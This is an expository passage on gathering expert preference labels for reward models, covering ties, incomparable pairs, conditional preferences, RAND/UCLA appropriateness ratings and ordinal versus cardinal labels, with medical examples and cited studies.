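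The developer must add the missing fact to the training data as well as to what the judge sees. The crowd workers in Anthropic's dataset knew whether they were judging helpfulness or harmlessness, but the reward model trained on the mixture wasn't given that information. Stating every relevant fact can also require too many versions of a question. Three yes-or-no facts give eight versions, and ten give 1,024.

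When a question leaves out facts that affect the choice, an expert can usually still answer by saying which conditions favor each option. UpToDate, a reference work for doctors, does this for achalasia, a disorder that makes swallowing difficult. Andrews and colleagues report that it suggests surgery for most healthy patients, but adds that those who want to avoid surgery and acid reflux, and accept a higher risk that the treatment will fail, can reasonably choose to have the muscle at the bottom of the esophagus stretched with a balloon.

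The diabetes physician could write "M if the eGFR is 45 or more, L if it is below 30". The developer can then make two copies of the man's question, one with an eGFR of 90 and one with an eGFR of 20, and record a clear winner for each. If the physician takes five minutes to read both answers and one to write the condition, those six minutes produce two comparisons with a known context instead of one with an unknown context. Her reply also shows that she wants to treat the range from 30 to 45 separately, which the developer would have missed by offering only "healthy" and "poor" as options.

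Computer scientists can store many such conditions compactly in a conditional preference network, or CP-net. Each feature of an option has a table that ranks its possible values, all else being equal, and arrows point to it from every feature that can change that ranking. Here, an arrow would run from kidney function to the choice of drug, and the drug's table would have one row for healthy kidneys and one for poor kidneys. With ten yes-or-no features that each depend on at most two others, the expert fills in at most 40 rows instead of ranking 1,024 combinations. But a network may leave two options unranked if each is better on a different feature, and someone must first break free-text answers down into features.

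People do seem to attach conditions to their preferences. Two participants interviewed by Keswani and colleagues said that a patient's children should count only if the children, or the patient, were young. Others gave weight to time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, when they thought the risk of dying on dialysis became serious. Most participants said that if-then rules or weighted features came closest to how they decided, although those who favoured weights couldn't give exact numbers. The researchers warn that covering every situation could take too many rules to be practical. Getting this much detail was also slow. Interviews planned for roughly 45 minutes covered only three comparisons, along with other questions about kidney allocation and AI.

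Letting the expert ask for the missing fact works well if the developer has it on file. Otherwise, the developer can include an answer like T, which asks the patient for it. A physician who sees only the question can then show that her preference depends on the missing fact by choosing that answer.

But asking isn't always worthwhile. If the only danger in the diabetes example were a mild stomach ache, the developer would not want to train a model to order a blood test every time. As the example stands, if p is the share of patients with poor kidneys, M is worth 10 − 60p on average and T is always worth 9, so testing first is better than M if more than one patient in 60 has poor kidneys. Pooled comparisons from physicians who had seen the charts would favour M until half the patients had poor kidneys.

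None of this shows the developer how an expert wants different cases to fit together. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe their priorities in words, turning these into formulas, and using the formulas to interpret each comparison. They haven't tested this with people, and they acknowledge that the translation into formulas could go wrong. The method also wouldn't reveal how much weight Ana's sister gives to equality, because her case-by-case answers still wouldn't reflect it.

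She could easily compare whole rules, however. If the developer asked whether Ana should get both goods or share them with Ben, she would immediately choose sharing. Similarly, a physician could compare what two AI systems would tell the same 20 patients. At five minutes per pair of answers, this would take an hour and 40 minutes, so it makes sense only for a few priorities that no single case can show, such as giving men and women the same advice.

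## Training on ties and incomparable pairs

A conditional preference turns into ordinary comparisons once someone supplies the missing fact, but a reply of "equal" or "can't rank" doesn't. The developer has to decide whether the training program will discard such a reply, split it between the two answers, or use a formula that gives it its own probability.

Developers commonly discard exact ties, and some discard weak preferences too. Meta's annotators graded their preferences for Llama 3 on four levels, but *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company trained only on the two strongest.

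### When to discard ties

Discarding ties is reasonable if the goal is to find out which of two AI models is better. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, treats this as a test of whether the new model's share of the decisive votes, p, differs from one half. A tie favours neither model, so it carries no information about which one is ahead. If δ = p − ½, the number of decisive votes needed is about

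n ≈ 2.63/δ²

for a 90% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. Suppose the new model wins 28 of 50 decisive votes in a pilot. Then δ is 0.06, and the company needs about 731 decisive votes.

Lee used votes from Chatbot Arena, where the judges are members of the public, to check the effect of ties. Counting each tie as half a vote for each model shrinks the margins. For a pair of models near the bottom of the range, the margin fell from 0.133 to 0.105, and Lee's estimate of the votes required rose from 186 to 300.

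Some of that rise comes from using a formula meant for whole votes. If 20% of votes are ties, the company in the example must collect about 910 votes to get 731 decisive ones. If each tie is split into half votes instead, δ falls to 0.048 and the formula gives 1,141 votes. But half votes vary less than whole ones, and correcting for this reduces the number to about 910. Discarding ties and splitting them are therefore equally good for finding the direction of a difference, as long as the calculation accounts for the lower variance.

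The argument doesn't extend to the size of the difference, which depends on the share of ties. A model that wins 56% of decisive votes leads by 10.8 percentage points of all votes if 10% are ties, but by only 1.2 points if 90% are. A company deciding whether to pay twice as much for the new model would want to know how large the lead is. Ties are also direct evidence for anyone trying to show that a cheaper model is just as good.

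A reward model, by contrast, scores individual answers. If the developer discards every tie, nothing in the loss prevents the model from giving very different scores to two answers that experts considered equal. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains reward models for video, reports that the Bradley–Terry model often gives tied videos very different scores.

### Two formulas for ties

Statisticians solved part of this problem decades ago. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model and uses them to train language models.

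P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed the first in 1967. They assumed that a judge can't sense a difference smaller than some threshold, and declares a tie when the difference she perceives falls below it. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A wins) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + ν·e^(r_B))

P(B wins) = e^(r_B) / (e^(r_B) + ν·e^(r_A))

and the rest of the probability goes to a tie. The parameter ν is at least 1, and its logarithm is the judge's threshold. Setting ν to 1 removes ties and gives back the Bradley–Terry model.

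Roger Davidson's version, from 1970, starts from a different requirement. He wanted the ratio of A's wins to B's wins to depend only on the two scores, as it does in the Bradley–Terry model, and the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. This gives

P(A wins) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B) + 2ν·√(e^(r_A)·e^(r_B)))

P(tie) = 2ν·√(e^(r_A)·e^(r_B)) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B) + 2ν·√(e^(r_A)·e^(r_B)))

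where ν is now zero or more, and zero means no ties. Chen and colleagues chose ν = 3 for the first formula and ν = 1 for the second, so that two equal answers tie half the time. The table uses the same values.

| Gap between the scores | Formula | Better answer wins | Tie | Worse answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | both | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | Rao–Kupper | 47.5% | 41.5% | 10.9% |
| 1 | Davidson | 38.7% | 47.0% | 14.3% |
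| 3 | Rao–Kupper | 87.0% | 11.4% | 1.6% |
| 3 | Davidson | 66.8% | 29.8% | 3.3% |

The formulas also predict the gap a developer would estimate by fitting an ordinary Bradley–Terry model instead. Suppose the true gap is 1. If judges behave as Davidson assumed, discarding ties leaves the estimate at 1, because the better answer still wins 2.7 times for every loss. If they behave as Rao and Kupper assumed, the better answer wins 4.4 times for every loss, and the estimate rises to 1.47. Counting each tie as half a win for each answer lowers the estimate in both cases, to 0.5 under Davidson's formula and 0.77 under Rao and Kupper's.

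Chen and colleagues tested both formulas on translation and summarisation, using direct preference optimisation. For translation, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic measure of quality. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, so the ties came from automatic scores rather than human labels.

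The results got worse when the researchers added the tied pairs to ordinary training and treated the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner. Adding them with either tie formula didn't worsen the results, and the trained models also stayed closer to their starting point. The formulas also helped models recognise ties. Under Rao and Kupper's rule, a model trained only on clear pairs identified 33% of the tied pairs in new data, while a model trained on both kinds of pair with Rao and Kupper's formula identified 72%. The second model was less accurate on clear pairs, at 75% compared with 87% for the first.

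Neither formula can represent incomparability. Both make a tie most likely when the scores are equal, so recording "can't rank" as a tie pulls the two scores together. The oncologist can't rank treatment L against treatment F, or the slightly improved L+ against F. Training on both replies as ties pulls L and L+ towards the same score, although she always prefers L+ to L.

### Graded labels

Liu and colleagues proposed a simpler method that covers ties and weak preferences together. Each comparison gets a label Z between 0 and 1, and the loss is

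−Z·log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − Z)·log σ(r_B − r_A)

A clear win for A is labeled 1, a clear win for B is labeled 0, and a tie is labeled 0.5, which is how the 2017 system stored ties. If A is "slightly better", the label could be 0.75. The researchers suggest telling annotators that this number means 75% of people would prefer A.

The method assumes that the labels for a pair average out to the share of the population that prefers A. If 80% of people prefer A, annotators with three buttons could press "A is better" (counted as 1) 60% of the time and "same" (counted as 0.5) 40% of the time, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Under this assumption, Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels make a reward model less prone to fitting noise. In their experiments, reward models were also more accurate when trained on finer labels, or when ties replaced some of the clear comparisons. The experiments were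 at least partly simulated, because one set of labels gave the exact population preference, which no annotator could supply.

People don't always behave as the assumption requires. On one question in the kidney study by McElfresh and colleagues, the favoured patient's share was 26 percentage points lower when participants could choose a coin flip, counted as 0.5, than when they had to pick a patient. Participants may have chosen the coin flip for reasons other than a tie, but people could also press a "same" button for other reasons.

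Later tests of soft labels have been less encouraging. *ResponseRank* (2025) labelled each pair with the average of several annotators' judgements, which is about as close to a population share as a real dataset gets. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, training on these labels did 0.4 percentage points worse than the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, a difference that could easily be chance.

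*RENEW* (2026) compared discarding ties with labelling them 0.5 when training models to predict what happens next in three puzzle environments. A program made the comparisons and declared a tie if two predictions were equally far from the truth. On the box-pushing game Sokoban, including ties cut a basic method's error from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised the error of *RENEW*'s own method from 0.078 to 0.085. Most of the differences were within the margin of error.

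A second approach is to learn the boundaries between grades from the data. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that there is no principled reason to set "slightly better" at 0.75 rather than 0.7. Their reward model subtracts one answer's score from the other's and compares the result with a series of thresholds, which it learns along with the scores. A result that falls between the two middle thresholds means "about equal". When there are only three possible replies and the thresholds are the same distance on either side of zero, the model is equivalent to Rao and Kupper's formula.

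The method matched or beat fixed margins and soft labels on several benchmarks, and about 85% of its predicted grades were within one level of the actual label. But the middle grade covers both answers that are about equal and answers the annotator is unsure about, so it still doesn't distinguish an expert who is torn from one who is indifferent.

Which ties a developer includes may also matter. *SoliReward* (2025) trains video reward models on ties between two good videos, to stop the model from giving one of them an extreme score for an irrelevant detail that a generator could then learn to produce. *SoliReward* also warns that wrongly pairing videos as ties makes the reward model worse at telling good from bad, which is another reason to keep "both are good" separate from "both are bad".

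*EditReward* (2025), which scores edited images, notes that tied images often have opposite strengths. One may follow the instruction better while the other looks better. It turns such a tie into two training examples, one in which the first image wins and one in which the second wins, and reports smoother training as a result. But if the model gives each image only one score, the losses for the two examples add up to exactly twice the loss for a label of 0.5. The model can then learn that the images are equal overall, but it needs a separate score for each quality to learn which image is better at what.

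### A model with several scores

Drago and colleagues give each option one score per objective. They developed their model for sequences of actions, such as a self-driving car's route, but the mathematics also applies to two treatments or two written answers.

With two objectives, let δ₁ be the first option's advantage on one objective and δ₂ its advantage on the other. A negative number means that the second option is ahead. Each of the four possible replies then gets a score of its own:

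- **The first is better:** (δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- **The second is better:** −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- **Equal:** α
- **Incomparable:** γ·|δ₁ − δ₂|/√2 + β

The probability of a reply is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all four replies. The constants α and β set how readily the expert says "equal" or "can't rank" in general, and γ sets how strongly she reacts to conflict. With more than two objectives, conflict is the standard deviation of the advantages. With one objective there is no conflict, and removing the fourth reply gives Davidson's formula.

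The oncologist's judgement fits this model well. She subtracts k days from a treatment's value for every day in hospital but can't settle on k, so the two objectives are her scores for k = 1 and k = 5. The table uses α = 3, β = 0 and γ = 0.4·√2 (about 0.566).

| First option against second | δ₁ | δ₂ | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical treatments | 0 | 0 | 4% | 4% | 87% | 4% |
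| L+ against L | 2 | 10 | 90% | 0% | 4% | 5% |
| L against F | 60 | −60 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| L+ against F | 62 | −50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| L with 30 days in hospital against F | 70 | −10 | 12% | 0% | 0% | 88% |

For example, the four scores for L+ against L are 6, −6, 3 and 3.2. The model predicts that she will usually prefer L+ to L but be unable to rank either against F. In the last row the conflict is milder, and she sometimes chooses L even though F is still ahead on one score.

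### Why fitting becomes harder

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model is a convex problem in the scores, so a program that keeps reducing the loss will reach its lowest point. Drago and colleagues prove that the problem can't be convex for any model that handles all four replies sensibly with two or more objectives.

The comparison of L and F shows why the loss isn't convex. The oncologist's reply, "can't rank", fits advantages of 60 and −60 as well as it fits −60 and 60, since it doesn't indicate which treatment is ahead on which objective. Both advantages are zero halfway between these two solutions, where the model predicts "equal" and gives "can't rank" a probability of only 4%. The loss therefore rises from almost 0 at either solution to about 3.1 at the midpoint, whereas a convex loss can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

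A program that lowers the loss step by step may therefore stop at a solution that isn't the best one. Drago and colleagues bound the error this can cause. Part of their bound grows with the share of incomparable replies, and collecting more data doesn't shrink that part. They give a method that finds the best solution for two objectives, but an efficient method for three remains an open problem.

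Even a perfect fit doesn't identify one best option, because the model has learned two scores but not how to weigh them against each other. If the first score gets weight w and the second 1 − w, L+ beats F when w is more than about 0.45, and F wins when it is less. L never wins, because L+ beats it on both scores. The output is therefore L+ and F, and the weights for which each is best. Economists call such a set of undominated options a Pareto front.

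This faithfully records what the oncologist thinks, but someone still has to decide on w before an AI system can reply to a patient. The developer could choose it, or the system could ask the patient how much he minds being in hospital.

With two objectives, you can't tell from the expert's replies which score belongs to which objective, and you can determine the strength of the conflict only up to an unknown scale. Drago and colleagues prove that any option that is best under some weighting of the learned scores is also best under some weighting of the expert's own scores, though the options found this way may miss some of the more extreme trade-offs. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of scores fit the same replies.

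The number of objectives also limits the model's practical use. When one option is better in every respect, we would expect an expert to choose it more often than she calls the pair incomparable. The model can guarantee this, along with sensible behaviour in extreme conflicts, only for two or three objectives. A physician who judges an answer on dosing, warnings, clarity and tone has four. The developer also has to know the number of objectives in advance.

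The evidence for the model is mathematical, apart from a small example in a simulated grid world. Drago and colleagues did not fit the model to any human judgements. Until someone does, a developer with an ordinary reward model should at least store "can't rank" answers separately and leave them out of any formula for ties.

### Simulated people who can't decide

Flanigan and Si studied how much a learner loses by forcing undecided people to choose, and how much it gains by letting them report indecision. Their participants, all simulated, were asked which of two candidates should receive something, such as a kidney. Every candidate had five features, and each participant weighted them differently, with weights that added up to 1. The learner had to recover these weights by choosing its questions carefully.

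In the first experiment, a simulated person was indifferent if the total evidence for both candidates was below 0.25, and in conflict if the difference in evidence was less than a quarter of the total. The learner used the Bradley–Terry model for everyone, but the simulated people followed that model when they were decided and used one of three rules when they were undecided.

| What undecided people did | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
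|---|---|---|
| Chose at random | 0.5% | 21% |
| Let their most important decisive feature settle it | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The losses measure how much worse the learned rule's choices were than the best ones, as a share of the gap between the best and worst candidates. The average loss was small. The learned weights were less accurate, with errors of 14% to 24% of the largest possible error, and in rare cases the resulting rule chose badly.

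The type of error depended on how people resolved their indecision. When they relied on their most important feature, the learner gave that feature too much weight in 38 of 40 runs. A physician who always decides by the risk of bleeding when she is torn could likewise train a reward model to give that risk more weight than she does.

The second experiment let people report that they were undecided. The results below come from a setting with more indecision, where both thresholds were 0.4. The error is the sum of the differences between the true and learned weights, and is at most 2.

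| How the learner handled indecision | Error in weights after 100 questions | Average loss after 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Used reports of indecision | 0.014 | 0.03% |
| Forced a choice, which followed the Bradley–Terry model | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| Discarded undecided replies | 0.34 | 1.8% |

The learner that used reports of indecision needed about 25 questions per person to bring its error below 0.05, while the learner trained on forced choices still had an error of 0.16 after 100. Asking people whether they were indifferent or in conflict made almost no further difference. Forcing a choice worked better only when indecision was extremely common, and even then only because the simulated people still answered exactly as the learner expected.

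Indecision is informative because it limits the weights from both sides. Suppose only two features matter, with weights w and 1 − w. Candidate A is ahead by 0.6 on the first feature, and candidate B is ahead by 0.3 on the second. If a person who makes no random errors has to choose and picks A, w must be above 0.33. If she reports a conflict instead, w must be between 0.23 and 0.45, using the threshold of a quarter from the first experiment.

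Discarding undecided replies did worst here. It suits Lee's question of which of two AI models people prefer, because a tie doesn't help answer it. But Flanigan and Si want to know how much a person cares about each feature, and the pairs that leave her undecided are the ones where her priorities nearly balance. A developer who hires experts usually wants to learn their priorities, so their undecided replies are worth keeping.

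The size of the benefit for real experts is much less certain. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from random noise, whereas Flanigan and Si note that real people might press the button to save effort. The learner also knew the five features and chose each question to be as informative as possible. Written answers don't come with a known set of features, and most developers don't choose their pairs this way. The kidney data also suggest that people decline to choose for several reasons, while the learner assumed the correct reason from the start.

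A developer could test this on real experts without a new training method. Half of a group of physicians would have to choose a winner in every pair, and the other half could also answer "equal" or "can't rank". The developer would fit a model to each half's replies and see which model better predicts the physicians' clear preferences on new pairs.

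## Rating each answer on its own

A physician can also score each answer separately instead of choosing between them. Unlike a forced choice, separate scores record how good she thinks each answer is and how far apart they are. If she rates the two apixaban answers 2 and 3 out of 9, she thinks the second is slightly better but that both are poor. If she rates them 7 and 8, the difference is just as small, but she might well send either one.

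Both depend on how she uses the scale. Her 3 may be a colleague's 5, just as ophthalmologists who agree on which eye looks worse use different cutoffs for plus disease. Her own standards may also shift over the years. Ratings also produce many ties, because nine numbers can't separate hundreds of answers.

### Nine experts and a nine-point scale

Medicine has a well-established way of collecting such ratings. In the 1980s, researchers at RAND, a non-profit research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles developed the appropriateness method to measure how often patients had operations they didn't need or missed ones they did. Clinical trials rarely cover every kind of patient, so the method combines the available evidence with experts' judgement. Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001), in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, describe the steps:

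1. Researchers review the evidence on a treatment. Clinicians list the kinds of patient who might come for it, and define every term they use.
2. The researchers recruit a panel of experts, often nine, from several specialties.
3. Each expert, working alone, rates the treatment for every kind of patient from 1 to 9. A 1 means that the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits, and a 9 means the reverse. Cost doesn't count.
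4. The panel meets for a day or two. Each expert sees their own ratings next to the spread of everyone's, and the group discusses the disagreements. Then they all rate everything again, alone. The moderator doesn't push them to agree.
5. The researchers take the median of the second set of ratings. A treatment is appropriate for that kind of patient if the median is 7 to 9, uncertain if it is 4 to 6, and inappropriate if it is 1 to 3.

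The treatment also counts as uncertain if the panel disagrees, whatever the median. With nine experts, disagreement usually means that at least three gave ratings of 1 to 3 and at least three gave ratings of 7 to 9.

The patient descriptions are very specific. One describes a patient with severe chest pain despite the best drug treatment, disease in two coronary arteries that spares one critical segment, a strongly positive stress test, low to moderate surgical risk, and a heart that pumps out 30% to 50% of the blood in its main chamber with each beat. Lists have ranged from about 200 descriptions to more than 3,000.

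Because the experts rate each treatment separately, they can approve several or none. One panel rated treatments for an enlarged prostate, comparing each with no active treatment. For a man of 70 or over with severe symptoms and certain test results, it rated surgery and drugs called alpha-blockers as appropriate, and another drug, finasteride, as inappropriate. If the panel had been forced to choose between surgery and alpha-blockers, it would have had to pick one over the other, although it approved of both.

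After rating a treatment as appropriate, a panel can also rate whether it is necessary, meaning that it would be improper for a doctor not to offer it.

### What a 5 can mean

According to Fitch and colleagues, an expert may give a 5 either because the benefits and harms are about equal or because she can't make the judgement for that patient. A reader can't tell from the rating alone which reason she had.

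The oncologist might give both cancer treatments, L and F, a 5. She would look indifferent, although she is torn between three more months of life and less time in hospital. She would probably give L+ a 5 as well, because two fewer days in hospital is too small an improvement to raise the rating on a nine-point scale. Her ratings would not show the one preference she is sure of, that L+ is better than L. If she rated survival and time in hospital separately, she might give L an 8 and a 4, and F a 5 and an 8. These ratings would show the conflict, but not how to resolve it.

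A panel's median can hide conflict between experts in the same way. Here are three imaginary panels of nine:

| Ratings | Median | Average | Experts at 1–3 | Experts at 7–9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 2, 2, 5, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

All three results are "uncertain", but only the first panel thinks the treatment is a close call. A developer who trained a reward model on the average rating would teach it that the answer was mediocre in every case. Keeping the nine separate ratings avoids this and takes no extra work.

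The panel's moderator tries to find out why the experts differ. Sometimes they are picturing different patients. For example, one list for heart procedures put negative and inconclusive stress tests in the same entry. The experts judged the two differently, so they split the entry and rated each part.

One recorded fact can change a rating greatly. A European panel of 14 rated endoscopy, a camera examination of the gullet and stomach, for patients with unexplained chest pain, no known coronary disease and normal heart tests. The median rating was 5 and the panel disagreed when the patient had not tried treatment for acid reflux, but the median was 8 and the panel agreed when the patient had tried it without success.

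Other disagreements remain after the discussion. Cardiologists may think angioplasty, which widens an artery with a balloon, highly appropriate for a patient while heart surgeons think it highly inappropriate. Ratings record such a dispute as long as nobody averages them, but they don't settle it.

### Would another panel agree?

Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, ran the whole procedure three times for each of two treatments, hysterectomy and coronary revascularisation (restoring blood flow to the heart). They drew each nine-person panel at random from a list of experts nominated by the specialist societies.

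The heart panels agreed with one another about whether treatment was inappropriate in 94% to 96% of scenarios, and the hysterectomy panels in 70% to 88%. Yet kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.52 and 0.51, respectively. This can happen when panels rate few scenarios inappropriate. Suppose two panels each rate 50 out of 1,000 scenarios inappropriate, and 25 of these are the same. They agree on 950 scenarios, or 95%, mainly because both rate so few inappropriate. But each panel disagrees with half of the other's "inappropriate" ratings, and kappa is 0.47.

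The heart panels agreed much more closely on when treatment was necessary, with a kappa of 0.83. Fitch and colleagues suggest that panels are more reliable where the scientific evidence is stronger, as it was for the heart procedures. The percentages fit this explanation, but the kappas for inappropriate treatment are almost identical.

When Shekelle and colleagues applied the panels' standards to real patients, the share of operations classified as inappropriate was twice as high under one panel's standards as under another's. They concluded that the ratings could help to compare groups of patients but shouldn't by themselves direct anyone's care. Shekelle later co-wrote a more favourable review with Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues (2012), *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity for assessing overuse*.

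Panels can also agree and be wrong, so it matters whether later evidence supports them. In 1984 a panel rated carotid endarterectomy, which clears a blocked artery in the neck, when only one randomised trial of it existed. Over the next 14 years, six more trials confirmed the panel's ratings for 44 kinds of patient and refuted none. Those 44 covered only about 30% of the operations that surgeons performed.

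The choice of experts also affects the ratings. Fitch and colleagues report that doctors who perform a procedure rate it highest and primary care doctors rate it lowest. A developer who asks only surgeons to rate answers about surgery should expect them to favor answers that recommend it, and switching to pairwise comparisons wouldn't remove that bias.

Individual specialists judging AI answers may agree with each other much less than two panels do. In the study by Sencar and colleagues, kappa among the three senior specialists was only 0.18. One expert's rating is less stable than the median of nine experts' ratings, so developers should have several experts rate at least some of the same answers.

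### Ratings and comparisons of the same AI answers

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether people who rate AI answers agree with people who compare them. They used 500 pairs of answers from an early model, Alpaca-7B. Thirteen crowd workers rated single answers from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared the pairs and could call the two answers equal. The researchers then turned the ratings into comparisons, so scores of 5 and 4 became a win for the first answer.

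The two methods gave different verdicts in 59.4% of cases. (The paper's text gives 58% for people and 59.4% for the AI judge, GPT-3.5, but its tables have these the other way round.) That sounds alarming, but most of the mismatches involve a tie:

| Verdicts from ratings and comparisons | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie by one method and a winner by the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
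| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

When ratings and comparisons both produced a winner, it was the same answer about two thirds of the time. Different people did the rating and the comparing, so they would have disagreed to some extent anyway. Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement among the people who compared answers, counting half a point when only one of the two verdicts was "equal". By the same rule, ratings and comparisons agree about 63% of the time. The two calculations weren't done in quite the same way, but they suggest that changing the method added little to the ordinary disagreement between people.

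GPT-3.5 gave both sets of verdicts, so a difference between judges can't explain its mismatches. Some of its ties came from the procedure, though, because the researchers recorded a tie whenever its choice changed with the order of the answers.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that people look for different qualities when rating answers than when comparing them. Their evidence is thin. The abstract says raters favoured denser answers, but in the example they discuss, raters penalised the denser answer and people comparing the answers preferred it.

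The choice of method affected how well the trained systems appeared to perform. The researchers used GPT-3.5's labels to train one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, and had each pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared these picks with answers from a stronger model, the comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time, the rating-trained model's picks 39.2%, and randomly picked answers 33.9%. When people rated the answers instead, the two models' picks did about equally well.

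In a later dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), the same contracted annotators did both tasks. They rated two answers on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities, then said which answer was better and how strongly they preferred it. They couldn't call a tie, but they could say that neither answer was valid.

The annotators' preferences closely matched the differences in helpfulness scores, with a correlation of 0.90. Some of this agreement may come from annotators wanting to stand by the ratings they had just given. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, the annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so a comparison can pick up differences too small for a five-point scale. These differences may not matter, though, since people who must choose can agree almost unanimously because of a trivial difference,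 as they did over one extra drink a week in the kidney study.

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of label and on both. To use the strength of a preference, they multiplied the usual loss by a number m from 1 to 3:

L = −m · log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

A "much better" pair therefore counted three times as much as a "slightly better" one. The scores below are from RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers.

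| Labels used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, direction and strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Ratings first, then comparisons with strength | 93.7 |

A further adjustment, chosen after trying nearly 30 settings, raised the best score to 94.1. The gains from combining the labels are small. Comparisons that also recorded the strength of each preference did almost as well as ratings, which suggests that much of what ratings added was information about how far apart the answers were.

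The models differed more in whether a score means anything by itself, which RewardBench doesn't test. The model trained only on ratings mostly gave scores between 0 and 4, where 4 meant perfectly helpful. The final combined model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and had no fixed meaning. The first model would be more useful for deciding whether an answer may go to a patient, despite its slightly lower RewardBench score.

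The annotators' agreement on preferences also looks better than it was. Weighted kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.88 after the researchers dropped outlying votes, pairs with widely spread votes, and pairs whose votes averaged about zero. This filtering may well be sensible for general training data, but with experts, the discarded pairs would be the first place to look for conflicts and missing facts.

### Why distance matters

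Economists call labels "ordinal" if they only rank the answers, and "cardinal" if they also measure how far apart the answers are. Two papers from 2025 argue that ordinal labels can't guarantee a good model, no matter how many a developer collects.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine two versions of a model that differ on three questions. The first avoids a dangerous medical error on one question, which is worth 100 points. The second answers the other two slightly better, which is worth 0.2 points each. The second wins two of the three pairwise comparisons, although the first is better by 99.6 points in total.

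As with the diabetes drugs, comparisons alone can't show which version is better. A developer could agree with every verdict, and so have an identical dataset, but need the other version because they cared much more about the other two questions.

A developer often can't train a model that gives the best answer to all three questions, because the same weights produce every answer. In one training run, Whitfill and Slocum found that the loss fell overall but rose on 27% of the examples they tracked.

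Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, ask how much a developer can lose in this way. They treat a model as a fixed set of previously learned strategies, plus a rule that assigns each question to a strategy. Further training changes only the rule. They assume that the comparisons are unlimited and free of errors, and that there are far more possible questions than strategies, so the model can't always tell which strategy suits a question best.

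Here is a small example of the kind they describe, with invented values. The model can't distinguish between three questions, so it has to use the same strategy for all of them.

| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

Strategy C has the highest total, but it isn't the best on any question. Standard training would choose A, which beats both others on two of the three questions. If C were worth only 0.1 on the third question, its total would fall to 1.9 and A would be the right choice, yet every comparison would come out the same. The diabetes answer that recommended a blood test resembled C, but there the model lacked a fact about the patient, whereas here it may have every fact and still be unable to identify which strategy fits.

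Zhao and colleagues prove that for any model of this kind and any training algorithm, some set of values leaves the trained model short of the best achievable one. The best model's average value is larger by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often real values are so unfavourable, or that training on comparisons usually goes badly.

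Even when people's choices are inconsistent, the share of wins can be a poor measure of how much better one answer is than another. The share gives that distance if people choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. But nearly everyone would prefer a sentence without a spelling mistake to one with it, and a correct dose to a dangerous one. Whitfill and Slocum point out that the formula would then treat the two improvements as equally important.

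Zhao and colleagues think that a few cardinal labels could supply what comparisons leave out. They cite a result from voting theory in which the loss stays within a constant factor while the number of labels grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. These labels could be as simple as flags on especially poor answers. For example, a physician could mostly compare answers and occasionally mark one as dangerous.

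### Putting a price on an improvement

Ordinary ratings only partly show how much better one answer is than another. Whitfill and Slocum object that a 5 out of 5 isn't five times as good as a 1. A scale also has a lowest and a highest score, so an unhelpful answer and a lethal one may both get a 1. On a scale from 1 to 9, the largest difference a physician can record is eight times the smallest, but the medical error in their example matters 500 times as much as either of the small improvements.

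Researchers asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with a better one, and collected more than 25,000 replies. The payments were hypothetical. Each judgement took roughly 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. To allow for some people naming larger sums than others, the researchers divided each person's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts.

In a small test, annotators said which of two model versions they preferred overall, when the versions differed on only three questions. Training on the payments favoured the preferred version 90.3% of the time, against 83.3% for training on comparisons. In a fuller training run, the two methods favoured the better answer about equally often, at 51.6% and 51.1%. When the researchers gave more weight to answers that people would pay more for, training on payments did better, at 56.7% against 52.8%. It did worse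 on style, at 55.6% against 66.7%. This trade-off is intended, because a developer who puts safety first should accept somewhat worse style.

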